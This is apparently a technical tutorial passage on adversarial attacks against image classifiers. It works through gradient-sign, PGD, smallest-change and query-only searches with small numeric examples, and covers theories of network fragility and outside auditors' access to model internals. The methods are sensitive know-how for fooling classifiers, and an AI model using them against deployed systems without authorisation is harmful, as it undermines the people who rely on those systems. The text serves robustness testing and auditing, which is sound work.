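The sign function replaces every positive slope with +1 and every negative slope with −1, so each pixel moves by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss. If two pixels have slopes of 0.5 and −2 and the budget is 0.1, they change by +0.1 and −0.1, and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.25. As long as the slopes stay the same, no other change within a maximum-norm budget can raise the loss more, because the pixels' contributions add up.

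In a linear model the slopes do stay the same, and the single step finds the exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues used logistic regression, which gives each pixel one weight wᵢ, adds a constant b, and turns the total into a probability. If the label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, the lowest margin that any allowed change can produce is

y · (Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b) − ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ|

They trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits and 99% after the single step with a budget of 0.25. Pixels in MNIST are almost all black or white, so people can still read digits after a change of that size. Because the model is linear, the 99% is the true worst-case error for this budget, and no cleverer search could raise it. (The penalty ε · Σ|wᵢ| also grows with the number of pixels, which is why high-dimensional inputs are so exposed.)

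For a deep network the step is only an approximation, but it was good enough to make the ordinary networks of 2014 fail. One example was a maxout network, in which each neuron outputs the largest of several weighted sums. With the same budget of 0.25, the step made it misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence that such networks behave almost linearly over these distances.

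### An example where one step overshoots

The following model has two inputs, small enough to work through by hand. Its margin is

m = 0.35 − x₁ − x₂ + 4 · max(0, x₂ − 0.1)

The last term acts like a neuron that switches on when x₂ passes 0.1. A negative m counts as a failure. The search starts at (0, 0), where m = 0.35, and may move each input by at most 0.3 in either direction.

At the start both slopes are −1, so raising either input lowers the margin. The single-step method therefore moves both by the full 0.3. The slopes predict a margin of 0.35 − 0.6 = −0.25, but the neuron has switched on along the way, and the real value at (0.3, 0.3) is

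0.35 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 4 × 0.2 = 0.55

The model is now further from failing than before. Steps of 0.1, with a new gradient each time, do better:

| Steps taken | Point | Margin m | Slopes for x₁ and x₂ | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.35 | −1, −1 | raise both |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.15 | −1, −1 | raise both |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.35 | −1, 3 | raise x₁, lower x₂ |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.1) | −0.05 | | failure found |

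The second step also overshoots and brings the margin back to 0.35, but the gradient there shows that x₂ has gone too far. (At exactly x₂ = 0.1 the slope is ambiguous, and the table follows the usual software convention that the neuron is still off. With the opposite convention the search goes through (0.2, 0) and arrives at the same failure.)

Even with only two inputs, random sampling is much slower than the gradient search, which needed three gradients. The failures fill two small triangles that meet along the line x₂ = 0.1, with areas of 0.00125 and about 0.00042. The allowed square has an area of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so about 1 point in 216 is a failure. Random sampling therefore needs about 216 tries on average to find a failure, and about 650 for a 95% chance of finding one.

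The gap between the predicted and the achieved drop in margin is also useful. For each image, *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) measures how far a single step falls short of the predicted drop and how much the result shifts when the search takes more steps, both as fractions of the predicted drop. In the example, the predicted drop is 0.6, the single step achieves −0.2 and the three steps achieve 0.4. In the paper's experiments, the typical shift in a short search helped to rank networks by how much their apparent robustness would fall in a longer one. A tester with many networks and little computing time could use this ranking to decide which of them to search more thoroughly.

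### Projected gradient descent

The repeated search in the table is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. Each step has the form

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(xₜ; θ), y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection back to the nearest allowed point. For a maximum-norm budget, the projection cuts each pixel's change back to at most ε and keeps its brightness between 0 and 1. For a Euclidean budget, the search usually steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to length α, and shrinks the total change if it has become too long. With a budget of 0.25, for example, a change of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and becomes (0.15, 0.2).

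The procedure takes about ten lines of Python. The tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* applies it, with a budget of 0.1 and 20 steps of 0.01, to a small MNIST network. The network misclassifies 1.06% of the unaltered test digits and 70.83% of the altered ones.

A run can begin at the original image or at a random point in the allowed set. Testers often repeat it from several random points and count the image as broken if any run succeeds. To see how much the result depends on the starting point, Mądry and colleagues ran the search up to about 100,000 times around individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended about as far apart as two random points in the allowed set, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no other gradient-based search would find much higher losses than PGD, though they acknowledged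 that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

Similar losses do not make restarts useless, because a single run that crosses the line is enough to break an image. Mądry and colleagues' own figures for an MNIST network that they had trained to resist PGD, with a budget of 0.3, show this:

| Search | Accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Single step | 95.6% |
| 40 steps, one start | 93.2% |
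| 100 steps, one start | 91.8% |
| 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

A similar case appears in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019). Increasing the search to 100 steps, without restarts, lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside researcher, Marius Mosbach, then ran 100 steps from 1,000 starting points and lowered it to 52.9%. He used only 1,000 test images, so chance could account for a percentage point or two of the difference, but probably not all of it.

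The conjecture has not held up as a general rule. Croce and Hein tested 43 networks, and the best fixed-step version of PGD on cross-entropy reduced the networks' average accuracy to 54.84%. A search with Croce and Hein's ratio objective and an adaptive step size also used only gradients, but reduced it to 48.53%.

### Step size and cycles

In the two-input example, a bad step size can keep the search from finding a failure. With steps of 0.3, the search goes to (0.3, 0.3), then to (0.3, 0), then back to (0.3, 0.3), and keeps repeating. The margin alternates between 0.55 and 0.05 and never becomes negative. With a step size of 0.075, a quarter of the budget, the search reaches a failure at (0.3, 0.075) on the fifth step. A lucky starting point can also help. From (0.05, −0.22), a single step of 0.3 leads to (0.3, 0.08), where the margin is −0.03.

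Even the successful search with steps of 0.1 eventually alternates between (0.3, 0.1), where the model fails, and (0.3, 0.2), where m = 0.25. After 20 steps it is at (0.3, 0.2), so a program that checks only the last point would report that the search found no failure. A search should therefore check every point and keep the best one. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) found that the standard PGD code in three popular software libraries did not check for success during the search.

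Doldo and colleagues stop the search as soon as it returns to an earlier point. In PGD with a fixed step size and no momentum, the next point depends only on the current one, so the search would otherwise repeat the same cycle forever. For one ImageNet network, stopping early cut the total from 29.1 million steps to 2.7 million without changing the measured robust accuracy of 58.15%. On two CIFAR-100 networks it saved less than 2% of the steps, because cycles rarely formed within the limit of 1,000 steps. When a search did make the network misclassify an image, it took a median of two or three steps on all 12 networks.

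Another remedy is to shrink the step during the search. Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, starts with a step of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points, which in a run of 100 steps come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the objective, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best value has not improved since. It then continues from the best point so far. In the example, halving is enough to find the failure. From (0.3, 0), a step of 0.15 overshoots to (0.3, 0.15), and the next halving leads to the failure at (0.3, 0.075). Auto-PGD also adds momentum, so each move keeps part of the previous one.

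Researchers disagree about how much this helps. Croce and Hein report that Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of 43 networks with cross-entropy and on 37 with the margin. Doldo and colleagues compared it with fixed-step PGD on seven networks, using cross-entropy, and found fixed-step PGD stronger on five, sometimes by more than ten percentage points. But some of their Auto-PGD results look too weak to settle the matter. They report that Auto-PGD left one well-known CIFAR-10 network with 69.35% accuracy, while Yu and colleagues, also using cross-entropy, momentum and a shrinking step, reduced that network's accuracy to 61.60% in only 100 steps. The safest conclusion is that an adaptive rule usually helps, but that a tester should also run a fixed-step search.

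Several recent proposals change the step rule. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) traces the fluctuations near an optimum to the sign function. A sign step of α is the same as multiplying the slope gᵢ by α/|gᵢ|, which grows without limit as the slope approaches zero. Its fix is to make each pixel's factor shrink steadily during the search. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) replaces the sign step with one that accounts for how large each pixel's slopes have been so far. Yu and colleagues simply reduce the step size from twice the budget to zero along a cosine curve.

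The Frank-Wolfe method needs no projection. At each step it finds the corner of the allowed set that looks best according to the current slopes and moves part of the way towards it, so it never leaves the set. In the example, the textbook fractions of 1, 2/3 and 1/2 take it to (0.3, 0.3), then (0.3, −0.1), then the failure at (0.3, 0.1). In *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025), the basic version lowered accuracy further than PGD on all three types of model and both datasets. More elaborate versions did worse, possibly because they changed too few pixels.

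### How many steps are enough

A search needs enough steps to cross the allowed set. From a random start, a pixel may have to move up to 2ε, so the number of steps times the step size should be at least 2ε. The search on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network took 40 steps of 0.01, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.4, although the allowed range was 0.6 wide.

Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the success rate against the number of steps for a few images and checking that the curve levels off. They say that searches on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a budget of 8 brightness levels and steps of one level generally level off in under 100 or 1,000 steps. They also recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the search finds more failures. This test can show that a search stopped too early, but it cannot detect a cycle. In the example with steps of 0.3, a million steps find no more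 failures than two steps do. Testers therefore also need to vary the step size and starting point. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes that the best settings differ considerably between attacks and between defences.

The number of failures is a better curve to track than the average loss, which can mislead. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), two networks trained to resist budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 had nearly the same loss curve over 20 steps, ending at averages of 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were very different.

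### Searching for the smallest change

PGD needs a budget set in advance. A smallest-change search looks for the nearest failure, however far away it is. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, calls this the harder problem, because the search has to find a failure and also bring it as close as possible to the original input.

Szegedy and colleagues searched this way in 2013, minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss. Their optimiser, L-BFGS, uses recent gradients to estimate how the slopes change. On the ImageNet network AlexNet, the average change over 64 images was 0.0065, or less than 2 of 255 brightness levels.

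Carlini and Wagner put the margin in place of the loss. For a chosen wrong class t, their Euclidean version is

minimise over δ: ‖δ‖² + c · max( max over i ≠ t of zᵢ(x + δ) − z_t(x + δ), −κ )

The second term falls until class t leads every other class by κ. The search stops at the boundary when κ = 0, and a larger κ requires a more confident mistake. Carlini and Wagner keep the pixels in range without a projection by writing each one as ½(tanh wᵢ + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimising over w.

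The weight c decides how the search trades size against success. In the two-input example, with any error as the goal, the search minimises

x₁² + x₂² + c · max(m, 0)

With c = 0.4, the minimum is at (0.2, 0.1), where m is still 0.05. For c ≥ 0.5, it is at (0.25, 0.1), where m = 0. This is the nearest point on the boundary, at a Euclidean distance of about 0.27, and the failures begin just beyond it. On real networks, a large c quickly leads the search to a failure that is further away than necessary, so Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c that works. They used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 steps each, or up to 200,000 steps per image, although about 1,000 steps per round usually came close to the best result.

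Carlini and Wagner tested the method on defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened probabilities from a first network. Its inventors had reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new search succeeded on every image. They also rounded the resulting images to whole brightness levels before counting successes, because saving an image as a file can erase a very small change.

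A smallest-change search gives the robust accuracy for every budget at once. At a budget of ε, robust accuracy is the share of images whose nearest known failure is more than ε away. Accuracy across the whole range matters because the ranking of networks can depend on the budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Frontiers* that 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking when the Euclidean budget varied. They also turned Auto-PGD into a smallest-change search. The search estimates the distance to the boundary from the current slopes, which would give 0.35/2 = 0.175 in the example, where the true maximum-norm distance is 0.25. It then tightens the limit after each success and loosens it after each miss.

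### Choosing a method and its settings

| Method | When to use it | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | Linear models, for which it is exact; a quick first check of any other model | 1 |
| Projected gradient descent | A specification with a fixed budget | About 100 to 1,000 per starting point |
| Smallest-change search | No obvious budget, or a need for results at many budgets | From several hundred to 200,000 |

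For PGD, a quarter of the budget is a reasonable first step size. Doldo and colleagues used it, and among the fixed steps in Croce and Hein's comparison, it most often gave the lowest accuracy. For the post office's digit reader, which has a budget of 0.1 for scanner faults, the step would be 0.025. The specification allows 20 starting points with 100 steps each, which requires at most 2,000 gradients per image and 20 million for all 10,000 images. The search needs fewer if it stops at the first failure. The office could use cross-entropy for half the starting points and the margin for the other half.

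The experiments by Scionis and colleagues give some guidance on how to divide a larger search. A program distributed 12,000 passes through the network per image among several smallest-change methods. Each gradient step uses one forward and one backward pass. The program chose the split that worked best on 17 networks, and the researchers then checked it on 13 others. For maximum-norm changes, 8,700 of the 12,000 passes went to random restarts and only 100 to runs aimed at a particular wrong class. For Euclidean changes, 4,000 went to restarts and 4,700 to runs aimed at particular classes. No run could use more than 500 steps, and for several methods the program stopped runs well before that, because trying a new starting point or target class worked better than taking more steps from the old one.

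## Why access to the model's internals helps so much

A searcher who has the network's parameters can compute the gradient, which shows how to make thousands of tiny changes to the input add up instead of cancelling out. Random trials almost never find such a combination. Computing the gradient takes about as much computation as running the network a few times, while measuring it without the parameters can take more than a hundred thousand runs.

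### Changes that add up

Take a linear score with n inputs,

s = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b

in which every weight has the same size w, though some weights are positive and others negative. The classifier picks one class if s is above zero and the other if it is below. Suppose that the score is positive and that a search may move each input up or down by ε. The most harmful change lowers every input with a positive weight and raises every input with a negative one. Each input then lowers the score by εw, and together they lower it by n · ε · w.

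If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down, the contributions mostly cancel, and the average effect on the score is zero. The contributions are independent, so their variances add up to n(εw)², and the typical size of the effect is the standard deviation, √n · ε · w. The best change therefore moves the score √n times as far as a typical random one.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. With weights of size 0.05 and ε = 0.1,

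best change: 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.92

typical random change: √784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 28 × 0.005 = 0.14

If the score starts at 3, the best change takes it to −0.92 and the classifier switches to the other class. A random change usually leaves it within a few tenths of 3. To bring the score down to zero, at least 692 of the 784 coin tosses would have to come out the harmful way, and the chance of that is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰. (The calculation ignores the rule that brightness must stay between 0 and 1, which would block some of the moves.)

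The advantage grows with the size of the image. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, or 150,528 inputs, and √150,528 is about 388.

When the weights differ in size, the ratio becomes Σ|wᵢ| / √(Σwᵢ²). For weights that follow a bell curve around zero, this is about 0.8 · √n, or 22 for an MNIST digit. If a single pixel carried all the weight, the ratio would be 1, and choosing signs at random would find the best change half the time. Under a Euclidean budget, the ratio is about √n whatever the weights, because a random direction in n dimensions has about 1/√n of its length along any given line.

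A neural network is not linear, but over short distances its gradient acts like the weights of a linear model. The same arithmetic helps explain why noise did much less harm than optimised changes in the MNIST experiments by Szegedy and colleagues. Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar gap when they used noise in training. Depending on the type of noise, networks trained on randomly altered digits still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of digits changed by one step of the fast gradient sign method, about the same as the 89.4% for their ordinary maxout network. A random change has no effect on the score on average, so it seldom gives the network a difficult example to learn from.

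### The price of a gradient

Someone who can only run the network can still measure a slope. They change input i by a small amount h, leave the other inputs alone, and compute

slope for input i ≈ (new score − old score) / h

For the colour photograph this takes one run on the original image and one for each of the 150,528 inputs, so 150,529 in total.

Backpropagation is so much faster because it calculates the slope at each hidden neuron once and reuses it for every input that feeds into that neuron. A backward pass usually takes one to two times as long as a forward pass, so computing a complete gradient takes about as long as two to three forward passes, however many inputs there are.

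If one run takes a hundredth of a second, computing the gradient with backpropagation takes about 0.03 seconds, and the one-by-one measurement takes 25 minutes. A search with 100 steps would take 3 seconds with backpropagation and almost 42 hours without it. Repeating the search for 10,000 test images on the same computer would take about 8 hours with backpropagation and 48 years without it.

The measured slopes are also less accurate. The network's curvature distorts them when h is large, and rounding errors distort them when h is very small. If the system returns only a label, nearly every measured slope is zero, because a slight change to one pixel almost never changes the label. Searchers without access can estimate a useful direction with fewer queries than it takes to measure every slope, but they still need many more runs than backpropagation does.

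### What else the internals reveal

A deployed classifier often has several parts, and a search can fail because it overlooks one of them. Suppose a system shrinks uploaded images from 896 × 896 pixels to 224 × 224 by keeping every fourth pixel in each direction. This discards 15 of every 16 pixels, so a searcher who doesn't know this will mostly change pixels that never reach the network. With access to the code, the searcher can follow the gradient through the shrinking step, as Uesato and colleagues did with the denoiser, and see which pixels affect the output.

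Some systems add a detector, a second model that rejects suspicious inputs. A failure then counts only if the classifier gets the input wrong and the detector lets it pass. A searcher who can see both models can raise

ℓ(f(x′; θ), y) − λ · d(x′)

where d(x′) is the detector's suspicion score and λ sets how much weight the search gives it. From outside, the searcher may see only a refusal, without knowing which part caused it or how close the input came to passing.

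Randomness also complicates the search. If a system shifts each image by a random amount before classifying it, a gradient computed for one shift may lead to a change that causes an error only for that shift. A searcher who knows that the shifts go up to 2 pixels in each direction, all equally likely, can average the loss over all 25 possibilities. The search then gives a failure rate for that image, such as 20 shifts out of 25, instead of a single wrong answer.

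Access also lets a tester read the activations, the values that neurons pass on while the network processes an input. Activations can show why a search has stalled, for instance because most neurons in a layer have switched off and pass back no slope. The search can also use them as a target, changing one image until its activations match those of a different image.

Finally, anyone who has the parameters can fine-tune the model, which means training a copy of it a little further on new examples. This goes beyond failure search because it changes the parameters, so the original may not share the copy's failures. Fine-tuning instead shows what the model could easily be made to do.

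### Is linearity the cause?

The √n calculation shows why a harmful direction is hard to find by chance, but not why a network that classifies ordinary images well is so sensitive along that direction.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that the cause was their high nonlinearity. In a linear score, the effect of the most harmful change grows with the number of inputs, even if no single pixel changes by more than ε. Deep networks use nearly linear components because these make them easier to train, so they would have the same weakness. A single step in the direction of the gradient's signs, with ε set to 0.007, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. A change of 0.007 is about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

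On this view the weakness comes from how people build and train networks, since a deep network can in principle represent a function that resists small changes. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, prove that for any finite training set there is a network that classifies every example correctly and has no adversarial example within a certain distance of any of them. That distance is half the gap between the closest two examples from opposite classes. The theorem covers only inputs near the training examples, and it does not guarantee that training will find such a network.

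The part of the argument about the number of inputs is weaker than it looks. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) point out that the ordinary score also grows with the number of pixels, so the change in score caused by the attack need not grow relative to it. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, added a little noise, and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers misclassified 2.7% of the test digits. Making 99% of the digits fail took a Euclidean change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The root-mean-square change per pixel was 0.16 in both cases, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

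Petersen and Zech nevertheless describe high dimension as a potential cause. The difference comes from what stays fixed as the dimension grows. For a linear classifier with random weights, they show that the maximum-norm change needed to flip the answer is usually tiny compared with the Euclidean norm of the image. But if the pixels keep their usual brightness, the image's Euclidean norm grows with √n, which can cancel the effect. Enlarging an image also adds pixels without adding much information, so the MNIST test shows only that the number of pixels alone does not make a classifier fragile. The advantage of the best change over random noise is unaffected, because it compares the two changes with each other and not with the score.

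Tanay and Griffin also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has random noise in its left half, and its right half is black for one class and white for the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and gives nearly equal weight to every pixel on the right. Changing a black image along the classifier's gradient turns the right half grey and then white, and by then a person would also put the image in the other class. Linear behaviour is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

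### Boundaries that lie too close to the data

In Tanay and Griffin's explanation, real images fill only a small part of the space of possible images. A classifier's decision boundary has to separate the classes within that part, but ordinary training doesn't determine how the boundary continues outside it, so the boundary can tilt until it lies close to the data.

Two inputs are enough to show the effect. Suppose that x₁ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, while x₂ barely varies, by about 0.001 either way. Compare two scores:

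s = x₁

s = x₁ + 100 · x₂

The extra term in the second score contributes only about 0.1 on the data, so both classifiers get every example right and test accuracy cannot distinguish them. But the point (1, 0) is at a distance of 1 from the first classifier's boundary and 1/√(1 + 100²), or about 0.01, from the second's, so a change about a hundred times smaller is enough to make the second classifier fail.

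Random noise would often cross such a boundary in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions it rarely points the right way. Petersen and Zech give a general condition for the case in which the right answer also follows a linear rule whose boundary, like the classifier's, passes through the origin. Let d be the distance from a correctly classified input to the classifier's boundary, D the distance to the true boundary, and φ the angle between the two weight vectors. An adversarial example exists just beyond the classifier's boundary if

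D > d · |cos φ|

The right-hand side shrinks as the tilt increases, so failures can exist even if the classifier's boundary is not close to the data. In the example above, D = 1, d = 0.01 and cos φ = 0.01, which easily meets the condition.

The argument also applies to networks whose activation function sets negative totals to zero, since they are linear within small regions. If the boundary lies in the same region as the input, the distance to it is the size of the score divided by the length of the score's gradient. A searcher with the gradient can therefore find the shortest path to a nearby failure and estimate its distance.

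To find out what causes the tilt, Tanay and Griffin varied regularisation, a training penalty that discourages a classifier from fitting every detail of its examples. They measured the angle between each classifier's weights and the line connecting the average 3 and the average 7. Across seven settings, the angle rose from about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation to 83 degrees with the weakest, and the test error was lowest in between. The strongly regularised classifiers failed only after visible changes that resembled the difference between a 3 and a 7, whereas the weakly regularised ones failed after faint, noise-like changes similar to those that fool GoogLeNet.

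They concluded that linear classifiers fail on faintly altered inputs because of overfitting, meaning that the classifier has learned accidents of its training set, and they suspected the same of deep networks. But overfitting alone would not explain one of their own results, in which a classifier became more fragile and also more accurate on new digits. When they first rescaled every pixel to vary by the same amount across the training set, the test error fell slightly, to 1.2%, but the angle rose to about 86 degrees. Rescaling gave a large weight to pixels near the edge of the image that hardly ever change, and altering those pixels was enough to change the classifier's answer.

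### Useful but fragile features

A classifier may depend on patterns that are fragile and nevertheless informative. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst allowed change:

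useful: E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

robustly useful: E[ min over x′ in N(x) of y · f(x′) ] > 0

In a hypothetical collection, every dog photograph (label y = +1) contains a faint texture of strength +0.02, and every cat photograph (y = −1) contains the same texture with strength −0.02. A feature f that divides this strength by 0.02 equals the label exactly, so y · f(x) is 1 for every photograph x. A search that can change the texture's strength by up to 0.03 can turn a dog's +0.02 into −0.01, which lowers the worst-case value of y · f(x) to −0.5. A person would never notice the texture, but the network uses it because training reinforces any pattern that predicts the label.

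To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. For each image, they chose another class, made a small optimised change to the image that led an ordinary network to classify it as that class, and used that class as the label. They chose the new class at random in one version and by a fixed rule in another, such as labelling every altered dog as a cat. A new network trained only on these images reached good accuracy on the original test set.

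Under the fixed rule, a network that had learned from the visible shapes would call dogs cats on the test set and do worse than guessing. The actual network's good accuracy must come from the small changes, so those changes carried real information about the classes.

A companion experiment removed the fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues took a network that had undergone adversarial training and recorded its activations in the layer before the output for each training image. For each recording, they changed an unrelated image by gradient descent until it produced the same activations, then gave it that training image's label. Ordinary training on these new images produced a network with good accuracy both on normal images and under attack. Repeating the procedure with an ordinary network's activations produced a network with good normal accuracy but almost no robustness. The results held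 when the new network had a different architecture, so the images were not just a coded copy of the first network's weights.

The explanation does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't rely on useful features, so a network trained on them learns nothing that helps with normal images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that the fragile features work well when a network learns from labels, but much less well for methods that learn from unlabelled images, which suggests that they are shortcuts for one kind of training.

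If separately trained networks learn similar fragile features, a change to an input that fools one network should often fool another. People who cannot see a model's parameters rely on this when they search for such changes using a substitute model.

### More features than neurons

A more recent explanation is based on how networks store features. Researchers who study networks' internals often treat a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space. A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other, but it can store more features if their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. This works well as long as only a few features are active at a time.

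The overlap creates interference. If the directions of two features have an overlap of 0.1, activating one with strength 0.05 also makes the other appear active with strength 0.005, which the network can ignore. But if 100 features each overlap this much with the same target feature and a search activates all of them, the target appears active with strength 0.5. If their contributions had random signs, the typical total would be only 0.05. The arithmetic is the same as for the 784 pixels. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that natural images rarely activate many interfering features together, while a searcher can create combinations that no natural image contains. Its example is ResNet-18, an image classifier that computes scores for 1,000 classes from only 512 numbers.

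Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on 30 small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. Each feature was active in the training data with a probability between 10% and 100%. Rarer features led to more superposition, and more superposition generally came with greater vulnerability. In one clear exception, vulnerability dropped when the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

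They also tested the reverse effect and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features that the small networks stored per neuron. In the networks they compared in detail, average interference was about twice as high without adversarial training as with it. On ImageNet, they used versions of ResNet-18 adversarially trained with different budgets. Nobody can count the features in a network of this size, so they trained a second model to reconstruct its activations from a small number of features. The reconstruction was more accurate for the more robust networks, as expected if they had less superposition. This evidence is indirect, because another difference between the networks might also have made their activations easier to reconstruct.

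### Which experiments separate the explanations

The black-and-white images rule out linearity as a sufficient cause. The relabelled photographs are the best evidence that overfitting is not the whole cause, because chance patterns in one training set should not help a new network classify fresh images. The photographs do not distinguish between fragile features and superposition, because, as Gorton and Lewis point out, an attack that combines genuine features in unusual ways would also produce images from which another network can learn.

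A better test would keep the training data the same and change only the amount of superposition. If vulnerability then fell, the data could not be the only cause. The experiment with 30 small networks does not quite do this, because making features rarer also changes the data. Adversarial training changes superposition without changing the underlying data, but it also affects robustness directly. Gorton and Lewis don't know how to control superposition in a realistic network, so they cannot show that superposition makes such networks vulnerable.

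Ilyas and colleagues built images from a robust network's activations, and ordinary training on those images gave a more robust network, which shows that the data matter. But the explanations can be true together. A pixel that hardly ever changes can be weakly informative, make the boundary more likely to tilt, and share its neurons with other features.

### How much access outside auditors need

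Developers can compute gradients for their own models. Auditors who examine a model for a regulator, a customer or the public depend on the developer for access, and researchers disagree about how much access auditors need.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than queries, because searches that use a model's internals find failures faster and can find some that queries miss. Access to the parts of a system also lets auditors test them separately. For example, a system may look safe from outside only because a filter blocks the model's harmful answers. Activations can help auditors explain a failure and predict related ones. Fine-tuning a copy of the model can reveal abilities that it does not normally show but that could return if somebody modified it. The paper also argues that auditors should see training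 data, code, documentation and internal test results, which would help them decide where to look.

A model's weights are valuable, and giving auditors access to them could lead to a leak. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the developer's premises, or send requests to an interface that computes gradients without releasing the weights. An interface still leaves some risk. For a linear score, the gradient with respect to the inputs is the list of weights, so a single gradient reveals everything except the constant b. A deep network reveals far less with each gradient, but the developer would still have to limit the number of requests.

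Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access. It protects trade secrets and private data better than fuller access does. It is also efficient and makes audits easier to standardise, because auditors can send the same queries to systems that work quite differently inside. To decide how much more access to grant, they compare an audit to a statistical test or a trial. The auditor starts by assuming that the system complies with a rule and needs enough evidence to reject that assumption.

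The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. To check whether a lender's model approves two groups at the same rate, an auditor needs only its decisions. About 4,800 applications from each group are enough to estimate the gap to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. A single input that makes a model fail also proves that it can fail, however the auditor found it. But if a developer claims that no small change to an image can fool its classifier, querying the model without finding such a change is only weak evidence for the claim, so the argument for access to the model's internals is much stronger.

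In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that model architecture stayed off limits. Without the architecture, evaluators cannot run backpropagation on their own. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors. The terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* include model checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and an analysis of model internals by the interpretability company Goodfire. OpenAI's list of shared resources does not mention gradients, and it describes METR's use of checkpoints as sampling, or generating outputs from them.

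## Searching with queries alone or with a substitute model

Testers who cannot compute gradients can search for failures by sending inputs to the model and reading its outputs. If the model returns a score for each class, they can estimate the gradient, or try random changes and keep those that bring the model closer to an error. If it returns only a label, they can follow the boundary where the label changes. If they can send only a few queries, they can find failures on a substitute model of their own and try them on the target.

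### Estimating the gradient from random directions

Measuring each slope separately takes more than 150,000 queries for a colour photograph. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA, changes every input at once instead. The searcher draws a random list v of +1s and −1s, queries the model on both sides of the current input x, and computes

g = [ m(x + δv) − m(x − δv) ] / (2δ) · v

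where m is the margin and δ is a small distance. The searcher averages several such estimates, takes a step of size α against the average, and projects the result back into the allowed set. The model has to reveal the scores of the right class and its nearest rival. Probabilities work too, because the difference between their logarithms equals the difference between the scores.

The two-input model used earlier to explain gradient steps shows how this works. Its margin is 0.35 − x₁ − x₂ + 4 · max(0, x₂ − 0.1), and the search starts at (0, 0). With δ = 0.05 and v = (1, 1), the two queries return 0.25 and 0.45, so

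g = (0.25 − 0.45) / 0.1 · (1, 1) = (−2, −2)

With v = (1, −1), both queries return 0.35 and the estimate is (0, 0). The average of the two estimates, (−1, −1), equals the true gradient. A step with α = 0.1 leads to (0.1, 0.1). There, the same two directions give an average of (−1, 1), so the second step leads to (0.2, 0). A third step reaches the failure at (0.3, 0.1). The three steps take 12 queries, compared with about 216 for random sampling.

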